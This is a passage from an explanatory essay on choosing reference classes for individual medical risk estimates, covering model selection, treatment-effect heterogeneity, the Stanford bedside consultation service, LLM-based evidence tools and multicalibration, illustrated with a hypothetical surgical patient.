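| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rate for everyone | 1 | 3,972.3 | 5% |
| Ana's surgeon, all others | 2 | 3,970.6 | 2% |
| Ana's 25 closest matches, all others | 2 | 3,967.3 | 20% |
| Reduced kidney function, all others | 2 | 3,906.5 | 12% |
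| Aged 70 or over, all others | 2 | 3,899.2 | 8% |

The age model has the best AIC, so Ana would have the operation. This is an odd way to settle her case, because AIC scores each model on all 10,000 patients. A model that singles out 25 of them can barely improve the total, even if it is right about all 25. The age model does well mainly because it separates 3,000 older people from 7,000 younger ones. A model that combined age, kidney function and diabetes would probably score better than all five, but its AIC would still measure how well it fits the whole population.

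AIC also does not reliably exclude irrelevant features. Adding an irrelevant feature such as eye colour would usually worsen a model's score, but about one time in six it would improve the score by chance. A developer who tested 600 irrelevant features one at a time would keep about 100.

Cheng limits the proposal to the courtroom, where each side puts forward a class and the court only has to decide which is better. In a cancer lawsuit, for example, the plaintiff might propose women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Ana has no opponent to suggest a rival class, so whoever builds her aid has to think of the candidate classes. AIC can only rank the classes that person includes.

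Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts Cheng's general approach but thinks a simpler tool fits better. *Feature selection* programs search a database for features that correlate with the outcome, and drop features that don't or that repeat information from others. To predict the price of a house, such a program would probably keep the number of bathrooms and drop the street number. The right class consists of all cases that share every relevant feature. If that class is too small, as it probably is for patients like Ana who had her surgeon, Franklin considers the problem unsolved, because any way of combining conflicting rates from wider classes would be unreliable.

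### Models that choose a class without naming one

A developer can also fit a prediction model without defining any class. The model will still rely on some past patients more than others, and for many methods a program can calculate by how much. Their predictions have the form

$$\hat{y}(x)=w_1(x)\,y_1+w_2(x)\,y_2+\dots+w_n(x)\,y_n$$

where yᵢ is 1 if past patient i had a complication and 0 if not, and wᵢ(x) is the weight that this patient gets in the estimate for a new patient with features x. An ordinary reference class is a special case. If the aid reports the rate among Ana's 25 matches, each of them has a weight of 1/25 and everyone else has a weight of zero.

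*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) writes nearest neighbours, linear regression and random forests in this form. *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes* (2024) extends the list to splines, kernel regression and boosted trees, among others. To see how differently these methods choose similar cases, suppose an aid has only the ages of five past patients, and Ana is 71.

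| Age of past patient | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two nearest neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear regression | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Forest of two trees | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With nearest neighbours, the two patients closest to Ana in age share the weight equally. In a linear regression on one feature, the weight of past patient i is

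$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

where x̄ is the average age, here 60. For the 80-year-old this is 1/5 + (11 × 20)/1,000, or 0.42. The 80-year-old counts for more than the 70-year-old, who is much closer to Ana's age, because patients at the ends of the range do most to tilt the line. The 40-year-old even has a negative weight, so a complication in that patient would slightly lower Ana's estimate. These weights show how much each patient influences the prediction, which is not quite the same as how similar the patient is to her.

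A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome in the new patient's group. In the example, one tree splits patients by whether they are over 65 and the other by whether they are over 55. Ana is grouped with two past patients in one tree and three in the other, and the forest averages each past patient's weight across the two trees. If the 60-year-old and the 80-year-old had complications, Ana's estimated risk would be 50% with nearest neighbours, 62% with the regression and 58% with the forest.

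The methods also differ in what determines the weights. As Curth and colleagues explain, the weights in nearest neighbours and linear regression depend only on the patients' features, not their outcomes. If a developer added eye colour to the regression, brown-eyed patients would count for slightly more in Ana's estimate, even if eye colour had nothing to do with complications. A tree-building program uses the outcomes to choose questions that separate patients with complications from patients without, which makes it an imperfect way of searching for Salmon's homogeneous classes.

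Developers could show such weights to users. *LGB+* (2026) reports them for economic forecasts made with a method that combines boosted trees and linear models. For a forecast of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates in late 2024, the most influential past quarter was the second quarter of 2022, with a weight of only 0.043. A similar list for Ana might include hundreds of patients, each with a small weight.

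### Learning a similarity measure from outcomes

A forest can also score how similar two patients are by counting how many of its trees put them in the same final group. Because the trees' questions were chosen using outcomes, patients who differ only in eye colour will nearly always end up in the same group. Curth and colleagues describe a tree as a nearest-neighbour method with a learned distance.

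Another way is to learn a weight for each feature. The program defines the distance between two patients as a weighted sum of their differences in age, kidney function, eye colour and so on. It leaves out each past patient in turn, predicts that patient's outcome from the nearest neighbours, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Eye colour should end up with a weight close to zero, because matching on it displaces neighbours who are more alike in features that predict the outcome. The developer has to test the weights on new patients, since a program with many weights can fit noise.

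Lee, Maslove and Dubin gave every feature equal weight in their intensive-care study, so an uninformative laboratory value counted as much as age. This may partly explain why counting deaths among the nearest patients predicted less well than the random forest in Lee's follow-up. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learned similarity.

A similarity measure learned from outcomes is specific to one outcome. The patients most like Ana for predicting a wound infection may not be those most like her for predicting a stroke. A general text embedding measures similarity the same way for every question. It comes from a network trained on general text, without data on which of these patients had complications. Notes on two patients who had the same operation at the same clinic may get similar embeddings even if only one patient has failing kidneys,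 because the kidney result takes up one line in a long note. In Salmon's terms, the embedding mixes relevant and irrelevant features in unknown proportions. A developer can reduce the mismatch by training the embedding further on patients' outcomes, but this requires outcome data and has to be repeated for each new outcome. Experiments can test whether a general embedding is good enough to help a language model predict, and a later section covers them.

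### Where the picture breaks down

For large neural networks, the weighted average is at best a loose description. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved the closest equivalent. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps that reduce its errors. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the trained network's output is

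$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i a_i(x)\,K(x,x_i)$$

where f₀(x) is the output before training. K(x, xᵢ) measures similarity in an unusual way. If the adjustments that change the network's estimate for a past patient, Ben, also change its estimate for Ana, then Ben and Ana are similar, and K adds this up over the whole of training. The factor aᵢ(x) depends on how wrong the network was about Ben along the way.

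So the sum is over the network's past errors, not outcomes. If the network predicted Ben's outcome well from the start, he contributes almost nothing, however similar he is to Ana. The factors can also be negative, and they change with the patient in question. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) calls this difficult to interpret, but Domingos thought the theorem made networks much easier to interpret.

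Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to the training methods developers actually use, which take larger steps on random batches of data. Their version describes the expected output, with a small error, and its assumptions exclude the ReLU, a very common building block of networks. They also point out that networks of realistic size do not use a fixed similarity measure, because the measure changes during training. Ana's doctor could not turn any of this into a list of comparable patients. Large language models present a further obstacle, because most of their training examples are passages of text, not patients with known outcomes.

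### Can neural networks find the right class?

A network might use a good class even if nobody can identify which class it uses. Buchholz thinks this happens in some settings, and argues that the way networks learn can add homogeneity to the narrowness and reliability that large databases offer.

The argument has two steps. First, training reduces the network's errors as far as possible, so a fully trained network must use every relevant feature. If it missed one, its errors could be reduced further. Second, training tends to settle on simple solutions in which many internal weights are close to zero, so irrelevant features have little influence. Together, these steps imply that the network uses all the relevant features and only those, which is what Salmon wanted. Buchholz says that when there are more features than cases, an older kind of model will leave out relevant features if AIC is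 used to keep it simple enough to avoid overfitting.

Buchholz notes that training can get stuck before it reaches the lowest possible error, and that small changes to the input can make some networks give wrong answers. The first step also has a weakness that matters for Ana, because a flexible network can reduce its training errors by also using irrelevant features, which help it memorise who had a complication. Buchholz's main example is image classification, where the pixels nearly always determine the right answer. Complications depend partly on chance, so Ana needs a probability. A network that fits its training data perfectly gives each past patient a risk of 0% or 100%, which is little help in estimating the rate among people like her.

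Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's conclusion for a different reason. Other researchers have found that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about individuals. For example, a developer might train two networks on data from Ana's hospital, using different random starting values, and find that they score equally well but put her at 7% and 14%. If training reliably led to the one right class for each person, the networks should agree.

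The two sides disagree partly about what would count as a solution. Buchholz asks only for a well-justified class that leads to accurate predictions, and a developer can use a network that predicts well without proving that its classes are the right ones. Roth and Tolbert ask whether anything singles out one figure for a given person. Their objection is more serious for Ana, because her decision depends on her own figure.

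They also doubt that anyone could recognise a homogeneous class. Salmon's definition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no one can test them all with a finite set of data. There are almost 17 million ways to split Ana's 25 matches into two groups, and one of them separates the five patients with complications from the 20 without. If the patients' records are detailed enough, some combination of features will match that split by chance, and a meaningless division will look highly relevant.

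Real divisions can be just as hard to detect. Suppose some feature in Ana's record splits people like her into two halves, with risks of 9% and 31%. She would have the operation at a 9% risk but refuse it at 31%. A developer would need about 50 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but Ana has only 25 matches in total.

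## The view that similar cases are those that would respond alike to treatment

All five of Ana's rates come from people who had the operation. To decide, she also needs to know what happened to people like her who went without it. She could know her complication risk exactly and still not know how much the operation would help her. Researchers who study treatment effects therefore look for past patients for whom the choice of treatment would make the same difference to the outcome as it would for Ana.

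*Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence-based medicine as a choice of reference class, the group of patients who count as similar. Doctors predict a patient's chance of an outcome under each treatment from how often that outcome occurred in similar patients who had the treatment. Traditionally the reference class has been everyone in a clinical trial, even though many people believe that patients respond differently to the same treatment.

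For a patient with features x, the effect of a treatment on the risk of a complication is

$$\tau(x)=P(\text{complication if treated}\mid x)-P(\text{complication if untreated}\mid x)$$

Differences between people in this quantity are called *treatment-effect heterogeneity*. They are harder to study than differences in risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A developer can compare Ana's predicted risk with what happens to her, but cannot check her predicted benefit that way.

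### The same drug, five times the benefit

Suppose a drug given before surgery cuts the risk of a serious complication by a quarter. It would lower a healthy patient's 4% risk to 3%. If the rate among Ana's closest matches is right, it would lower her risk from 20% to 15%. Both risks fall by the same proportion, but Ana's falls by five percentage points and the healthy patient's by only one. Surgeons would have to treat 100 patients like the healthy one to prevent one complication, but only 20 like Ana.

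This matters once the drug can cause harm. If it causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, whatever their health, and a bleed is as bad as a complication, the healthy patient should refuse the drug and Ana should take it. The reference class still matters, though. With the kidney group's rate, the drug lowers Ana's risk from 12% to 9%, but the risk of bleeding brings the total to 11%, still above her 10% threshold for having the operation. With her age group's rate, the benefit is two percentage points, and the bleeding cancels it. With her surgeon's 2% rate, the drug would do more harm than good.

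In this example, people with the same starting risk gain the same amount, so a good prognostic match is also a good match for choosing the drug. This no longer holds when the relative effect varies between patients. Two patients might both have a 20% risk of a complication, one mainly from blood clots and the other mainly from infection. An anticlotting drug would help the first but only expose the second to a risk of bleeding.

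*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which the drugs reduced deaths within 30 days overall. But the benefit depended heavily on patients' levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, and nearly half the patients had levels so low that a model predicted no benefit for them. The scores that researchers used to predict death did not include this marker, so patients with equal scores could respond quite differently.

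### When the treated patients were sicker

An aid could try to estimate both halves of τ(x) from hospital records, by comparing similar patients who got different treatments. The trouble is that doctors choose treatments for a reason. Suppose they mostly gave a stronger drug to patients with severe illness, and that it cut the risk by a quarter compared with the usual drug:

| Illness | Complications on the usual drug | Complications on the stronger drug |
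| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 32 of 800 (4%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Severe | 40 of 200 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| All patients | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 126 of 1,000 (12.6%) |

The stronger drug did better in both groups but much worse overall, because most of the people who took it were severely ill. This distortion is called *confounding*. An aid that reported only the overall results would steer patients away from the better drug.

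The remedy is to compare patients who were equally ill and then combine the results. If all 2,000 patients had taken the usual drug, about 240 (12%) would have had a complication, compared with 180 (9%) if they had all taken the stronger drug. But this only works if the records show how ill each patient was. A doctor may see that a patient looks frail and choose the gentler treatment without recording the frailty.

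Confounding could affect Ana's figures too. Her surgeon's 2% might reflect skill or a habit of turning down risky patients. If the aid compared people who had the operation with people who did not, the second group would probably include many who were too frail for surgery. They would have done badly anyway, so the operation would look more helpful than it is.

A randomised trial avoids this by assigning treatments at random, so sicker patients end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. But the main result is an average over everyone in the trial, and Ana wants to know whether it applies to her.

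### Splitting a trial one feature at a time

Researchers have usually tried to answer that with subgroup analysis. They divide the participants into men and women, or people with and without diabetes, and calculate the treatment effect in each part. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, produced the best-known warning against this. It randomised 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack and found that aspirin clearly reduced deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over the next five weeks. The investigators then divided the participants by star sign:

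| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Chance explains the first row better than the literal reading, which is that doctors should not give aspirin to Geminis and Libras. Each of the twelve signs has only about 1,430 patients, so even if aspirin works equally well for every sign, there is a 58% chance that it will appear useless or harmful in at least one. Few people would believe a result about star signs, but they might well believe the same numbers if the first row were labelled "patients with diabetes". A team that tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

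Subgroup analysis also misses real differences. If researchers split a trial in half, the difference between the two halves' effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the effect itself, and trials are rarely that big.

Ana would find the results hard to use even if they were all correct. A trial might find a large benefit in people over 70, a small one in people with diabetes and none in people with reduced kidney function, and Ana belongs to all three groups. Selby and colleagues list this among the limits of one-at-a-time comparisons. It is the reference class problem again, with treatment effects in place of risks. Such features also tend to occur together, and *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which reanalyses a stroke trial, gives this as a reason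 to consider patients' risk factors jointly.

### Modelling risk and modelling effects

In *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020), an expert panel described how to predict differences in patients' responses to treatment, including two ways of using many features at once.

*Risk modelling* groups a trial's participants by prognosis:

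1. Take a model that predicts the trial's main outcome from what doctors knew about each participant at the start. The panel prefers an existing model that others have validated. If there is none, researchers can build one from the trial's own data, using participants from both treatment groups.
2. Calculate every participant's predicted risk and divide them into a few bands, such as quarters, fixed in advance.
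3. Within each band, compare the people who got the treatment with the people who did not. Randomisation makes this a fair comparison.
4. Report the relative and absolute effects in each band, and check whether the differences are large enough to justify different decisions.

If the drug in Ana's example had been through a large trial, the result might look like this:

| Quarter of participants | Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Benefit, in points | Patients treated per complication prevented |
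| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 4% | 3% | 1 | 100 |
| Second | 8% | 6% | 2 | 50 |
| Third | 12% | 9% | 3 | 33 |
| Highest risk | 20% | 15% | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone | 11% | 8.25% | 2.75 | 36 |

The average benefit of 2.75 points exceeds the 2% risk of bleeding, so the trial's overall result supports giving everyone the drug. But the table shows that doing so would harm the quarter of patients at lowest risk and give the second quarter no net benefit. Researchers use the term *risk magnification* for this pattern, in which a constant relative effect produces a larger absolute benefit in people at higher risk. The PATH panel recommends risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect, and considers absolute effects more important than relative ones for patients making a decision.

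*Effect modelling* tries to estimate the treatment effect directly. In a regression, this means adding terms that let the drug work differently in different people. With kidney disease as the only feature, the formula would be

log-odds of a complication = b₀ + b₁ × kidney disease + c × drug + d × drug × kidney disease

where "drug" and "kidney disease" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If c is −0.7, the drug halves the odds of a complication for people with healthy kidneys. If d is +0.7, it does nothing for people with kidney disease. To estimate Ana's benefit, the program calculates her risk twice, once with the drug and once without it, and subtracts.

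A realistic model has many such d's, and each is hard to estimate because it is a subgroup difference. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* therefore recommends penalizing these terms, which pulls each d towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

*Causal forests* are a more flexible version. An ordinary random forest uses questions that separate patients with complications from those without. A causal forest instead uses questions that separate patients who benefited more from those who benefited less. It therefore learns a similarity measure for treatment response, which fits this view most closely, but its flexibility also makes it easy to find patterns that are not there. The PATH panel recommends effect modelling mainly when researchers already have good reason to suspect that particular features change the treatment's effect,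 and it suggests testing the model on patients from outside the original trial. It advises caution with any search for differences in a trial that found no overall effect.

### How the two methods have performed

Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH statement and used one or both methods. They judged the credibility of each claim that the treatment effect varied by considering how many features the researchers had tested, how much prior evidence supported them, whether the cut-off points came from the data and how easily chance could explain the result.

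| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects varied | 23 | 31 |
| Claims judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The criteria themselves partly explain the gap. A risk model tests a single feature, the risk score, which has strong theory behind it, and the reviewers say they expected risk models to do well. One reviewer, David Kent, also led the work on the PATH statement. But there were also other reasons to doubt the effect models. They tested a median of 17 features in a median of about 2,300 patients. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. In another report, the evidence changed when the researchers changed the random numbers that start the algorithm.

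Effect models were much more likely to be credible if they had been tested on outside patients. Nine of the ten credible models had passed such a test, but most of the others had never been tested this way. In seven reports that used both methods on the same trials, effect modelling added something new only in the pneumonia analysis, where C-reactive protein mattered a great deal.

Twenty-four of the 65 reports found credible differences that were large enough that they could change decisions. In 19 of them, the treatment worked overall, but the models identified groups, ranging from 5% to 67% of participants, who could expect no benefit or possibly net harm. One trial found that the anticlotting drug apixaban roughly halved the rate of clots in people with cancer, but the two thirds of patients with a starting risk below 8% got no benefit and had more bleeding.

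Benefit did not always grow with risk. In a trial of implanted defibrillators for heart failure, patients in the middle of the risk range benefited most. Selby and colleagues suggest that some people at very high risk have irreversible disease or are likely to die of something else. Matching on prognosis is a sensible default for estimating benefit, but an aid that simply applied a drug's average relative effect to Ana's risk could be badly wrong if her risk were very high.

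### The Stanford consultation service

These methods need a trial, and there isn't one for many of the questions doctors ask. In 2014, *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* proposed letting clinicians consult other patients' records at the bedside for such questions. A consultation service at Stanford grew out of this work and ran as a study from 2017 to August 2019. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*, by Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, reports on its first 100 requests.

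A doctor emailed a question to a team of four. A clinician on the team then met the doctor to agree on the patients to include, the treatment, what to compare it with, the outcome and the follow-up period. A data specialist built the group of patients from one of three databases: the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients, or one of two sets of American insurance claims, covering 124 million and 53 million people. Another member ran the statistics, and the team explained the written report to the doctor in person. Insurance claims contain no laboratory results, so a doctor who defined the group by a blood test could use only the Stanford records.

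The team soon began searching the records during the first conversation. If a criterion left very few patients, the clinician said so, and the doctor could loosen it. Both understood that they were trading narrowness for a larger sample. The group therefore depends partly on what the database happens to hold, but they loosened the criteria according to the number of patients, which is much safer than adjusting them after seeing how the patients fared.

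The 100 requests came from 53 users, and the team completed 83. The other 17 failed because data were missing, too few patients qualified, the team could not define the group, or the question required a type of study the service did not offer. The median wait was five days, and the team estimated the cost at about $550 per consultation.

Of the completed consultations, 48 only described what had happened to a group of patients. One concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a rare condition that damages several separate nerves. The team summarised the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age. The summary and further tests suggested that the child's symptoms followed a viral infection, and the child improved on steroids. The other 35 consultations compared treatments. In one, a patient with melanoma had a herpes infection flare up after taking a new cancer drug. Among 587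 similar patients, the rate of flare-ups did not differ between those on drugs of that class and those on other cancer drugs.

Ten consultations changed patient care, according to the doctors when they received the report. Fifty-two guided further research and 27 had no clear consequence. None of the 29 requests about the outcomes of approved drugs changed care. Callahan and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better, and they say such a study is still needed.

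### Two kinds of matching

The service addressed confounding in treatment comparisons by *matching*, which means pairing people who got one treatment with similar people who got the other. The team used two methods and reported both results.

The simple method matched patients on age, gender, length of medical record and the year they entered the group. The program measured each difference relative to how much that feature normally varies, allowed for correlations between features, and rejected any pair whose total distance exceeded a fixed limit. The method is easy to explain, but it doesn't account for how ill patients are. In the earlier example of the stronger drug, it would have removed little of the distortion unless severity was correlated with age.

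The second method used *propensity scores*. A patient's propensity score is the probability of getting the treatment, given everything in the record beforehand:

$$e(x)=P(\text{treated}\mid x)$$

The program uses a logistic regression on earlier diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions to estimate each patient's probability of being treated, then pairs treated and untreated patients with similar probabilities. If 200 of 1,000 mildly ill patients and 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients took the stronger drug, their probabilities are 20% and 80%, so matching compares mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe ones.

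Patients with the same score may not look alike. A 50-year-old with one severe illness and an 80-year-old with several milder ones might both have had a 60% chance of getting the drug. Matching makes the two treatment groups comparable on average, which a fair comparison requires, but Ana's doctor might see no resemblance between two matched patients.

Matching makes treated patients resemble untreated ones, while the definition of the group, which the doctor and the team agree on at the start, makes all of them resemble Ana. If the group is broad, even perfect matching gives an average effect that may differ from the treatment's effect on her.

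### How often the comparisons were wrong

Callahan and colleagues tested their methods on pairs of drugs and outcomes that other researchers had listed as unrelated. Any effect the program found in such a pair was presumably false. Stanford had enough patients to test 137 pairs from one list and 42 from another.

| List of unrelated pairs | Pairs tested | Effects found | False positive rate | Expected from chance at the 5% level |
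| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMOP | 137 | 27 | 20% | 7 |
| EU-ADR | 42 | 7 | 17% | 2 |

The program raised about four times as many false alarms as chance alone would produce. The most likely cause is confounding that the records did not capture, although some of the listed pairs may really be related. The rates apply to comparisons of how soon an outcome occurs, which made up 17 of the 83 consultations.

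When a method has a 20% false positive rate, how much a doctor can trust a positive result depends on how often the treatments being compared really differ. Suppose doctors ask for 100 comparisons, 20 of them involve a real difference, and the method detects 80% of those. It would find 16 real effects and 16 false ones, so half of its positive results would be correct. If 50 of the comparisons involved a real difference, it would find 40 real effects and 10 false ones, and 80% of its positive results would be correct.

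The team also repeated some consultations in another database. Results agreed for 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) between Stanford and one set of insurance claims, and for 39 of 53 (74%) between Stanford and the other. Results counted as agreeing if both databases showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed one. For roughly three outcomes in ten, then, a doctor's answer would have depended on which database the team searched. Callahan and colleagues point out that randomised trials agree with each other at similar rates, between 67% and 87%. That comparison is reassuring, but databases can also agree because they share a bias, for example if doctors everywhere give a certain drug to sicker people.

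### Tools that automate the comparison

A service that takes five days and employs several specialists can handle only a few of a hospital's questions. Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient is meant to give doctors such comparisons inside the record system, without their having to ask a team. Epic's *'Best Care' Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would begin within a year, starting with high blood pressure. Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) still described the feature as forthcoming.

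In November 2026, Epic's *Cosmos* web page listed the tool among features that were recently released or still in development, and described what physicians "will be able to" explore. The page gives no figures on how many doctors use the tool or how reliable its comparisons are, so it is unclear whether its false positive rate is higher or lower than Stanford's.

The 2023 overview shows which features the tool might draw on. Cosmos holds diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, vital signs and much else, so the tool could find patients whose health closely matches Ana's. But the overview lists only the provider's specialty for care teams, so a comparison based on those data could not take her surgeon's 2% into account.

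ChatRWD, made by the American company Atropos Health, keeps more of the Stanford procedure but uses a language model for most of the steps. The model breaks a doctor's question into a patient group, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, then looks up definitions of the relevant conditions in a library. The system writes a database query and passes the results to conventional statistical software. The doctor can correct the definitions before the study runs.

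*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatRWD with four other systems on 50 clinical questions. Nine physicians graded the answers.

| System | Relevant and evidence-based answers | Good enough to justify or change practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 | 2–10% | 2–4% |
| OpenEvidence, which searches published literature | 24% | 30% |
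| ChatRWD | 58% | 44% |

Eighteen of the paper's 27 authors list Atropos Health as an affiliation. The physicians knew which system had produced each answer, and the researchers chose only questions that suited the kind of study ChatRWD performs. The general models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without patient data, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, especially ones that can search databases. The physicians judged whether each answer looked sound, but nobody could check the answers against the treatment's true effect.

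When reviewers found ChatRWD's answers irrelevant, the most common reason was a badly specified study, nearly always because a patient group or treatment was defined wrongly. In one case, the "migraine medications" included antibiotics. In another, a group of leg surgery patients included people who had surgery on their arms. A doctor who read only the final percentages could not have noticed these errors.

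### Is a rough comparison better than none?

In June 2024, the health news site STAT published an essay by Saurabh Gombar arguing against automating such comparisons in their simple form. Gombar co-wrote the reports on the Stanford service and on ChatRWD and is the chief medical officer of Atropos, so he is criticising products that compete with his company's. Health IT Outcomes reports that Atropos and the consulting firm Guidehouse have launched a tool that also delivers evidence from patient records within doctors' normal workflow.

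Gombar imagines a patient whose blood pressure is still too high after six months on a low dose of losartan. The record system finds 10,000 "similar" patients and shows how their blood pressure and heart attack risk changed on half a dozen treatments. Hydrochlorothiazide looks best, so the doctor adds it. A year later the patient has gout, which drugs of that type make more likely.

The system defined "similar" without asking the doctor what mattered about this patient. It may also have mixed people at different stages of treatment. A person's blood pressure can be uncontrolled many times over the years, and if the system counts every occasion, the most intensive treatment will probably show both the best control and the most side effects. The screen showed no margin of error, and the records were messy. Gombar wants such tools to correct for confounding, use open definitions of each condition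 and let others trace every recommendation back to its data and code.

The case is invented, and better matching alone might not have prevented the gout, because the screen showed only blood pressure and heart attacks. An aid has to include a treatment's harms as well as its benefits, and patients who are similar in one respect may differ in the other. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* makes a more careful comparison of blood pressure drugs. It extends risk modelling from trials to ordinary medical records, using three databases to compare thiazides, the family that includes hydrochlorothiazide, with another common type of drug. The researchers adjusted for recorded confounders within each band of predicted risk and looked at nine safety outcomes as well as three benefits. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice of drug made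 almost no difference to any of the three benefits.

Defenders of the Stanford service reply that doctors often have nothing better. Callahan and colleagues note that trial results often do not apply to ordinary patients, who tend to have several conditions and take many medicines. Low and colleagues add that in some specialties good evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily decisions. Trials may offer little guidance for a patient like Ana, who is 71 and has diabetes and reduced kidney function.

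Without a comparison, Ana's doctor would rely on memory and colleagues' opinions, which suffer from the same confounding and rest on far fewer patients. That is a good reason to look at the records, but a weaker reason to trust a percentage on a screen, because a doctor who knows the evidence is thin may be more careful than one who sees a figure based on 10,000 people. The Stanford team could at least explain its doubts in person.

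The 2014 proposal also suggested using the questions doctors asked through the green button to find where they lacked good evidence. Hospitals could then fill those gaps by randomising patients between treatments during routine care. If surgeons had randomised who got the drug in Ana's example, her aid could compare earlier patients without accounting for why some got it and others did not.

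## The view that a prediction should hold up in many classes at once

Reichenbach, Salmon and the researchers who study treatment effects disagree about which past patients are like Ana, but they all look for one group whose results should apply to her. Some computer scientists instead estimate everyone's risk with a single model, compare its predictions with the outcome rates in many groups, and correct the model wherever the two differ.

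A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert retell hints at why several groups together can be more informative than any one of them. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them paid. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether one counts him as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. Together, the three counts show that he did pay. The nine Scouts and two Canadians who paid would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap, but only ten people paid. So someone who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person there who is both.

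Medical records rarely give such a clear answer. But each group's rate still limits the possible estimates, and a model can stay within many of those limits at once.

### From individuals to groups

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) summarises the statistician Philip Dawid's distinction between two ways of thinking about one person's risk. In the first, which goes from groups to individuals, a statistician measures the complication rate in some suitable group that includes Ana and treats it as her risk.

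In the second, a developer starts with a model that predicts each patient's risk and goes from individuals to groups. Nobody can check Ana's predicted risk on its own, because she will either have a complication or not. But the model also implies a complication rate for any group, equal to the average of its members' predicted risks. If that average is far from the observed rate in a large group, the model must be wrong about some patients in that group.

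Roth and Tolbert call a model f *ε-consistent* with a class S if

$$\left|\,\text{average of } f(x) \text{ over } S-P(\text{complication}\mid S)\,\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. The first section described two simple rules for Ana's 10,000 patients, one based only on kidney function and one based only on age. Both were perfectly calibrated, but neither is consistent with the other's class. If half of the 800 kidney patients are 70 or over, the averages are:

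| Class | Observed rate | Kidney rule | Age rule | Corrected rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who had the operation | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Aged 70 or over | 8% | 5.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Reduced kidney function | 12% | 12% | 5.9% | 12% |
| *Ana's own estimate* | | *12%* | *8%* | *13.9%* |

To get the last column, a program can start with the kidney rule and add 2.6 points to the estimate of everyone aged 70 or over. The average for kidney patients is then too high, at 13.3%, so the program lowers their estimates, and it keeps correcting each class in turn by smaller and smaller amounts. The final rule gives everyone 3.3%, plus 3.8 points for being 70 or over and 6.8 points for reduced kidney function. Starting from the age rule gives the same result. Each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop for any tolerance above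 zero.

A model is *multicalibrated* with respect to a collection of classes if it is ε-consistent with all of them at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination, and showed that a program can achieve it with a reasonable amount of data. The classes may overlap, and the model's own predictions may define some of them. Most versions use such classes to set a stricter requirement, that predictions be about right within every group at every level of risk. For example, among older patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk of a complication, about 20% should have one.

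According to Roth and Tolbert, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from a thousand classes to a million roughly doubles that part of the requirement. The size of the smallest class matters far more.

### One patient's problem and everyone's

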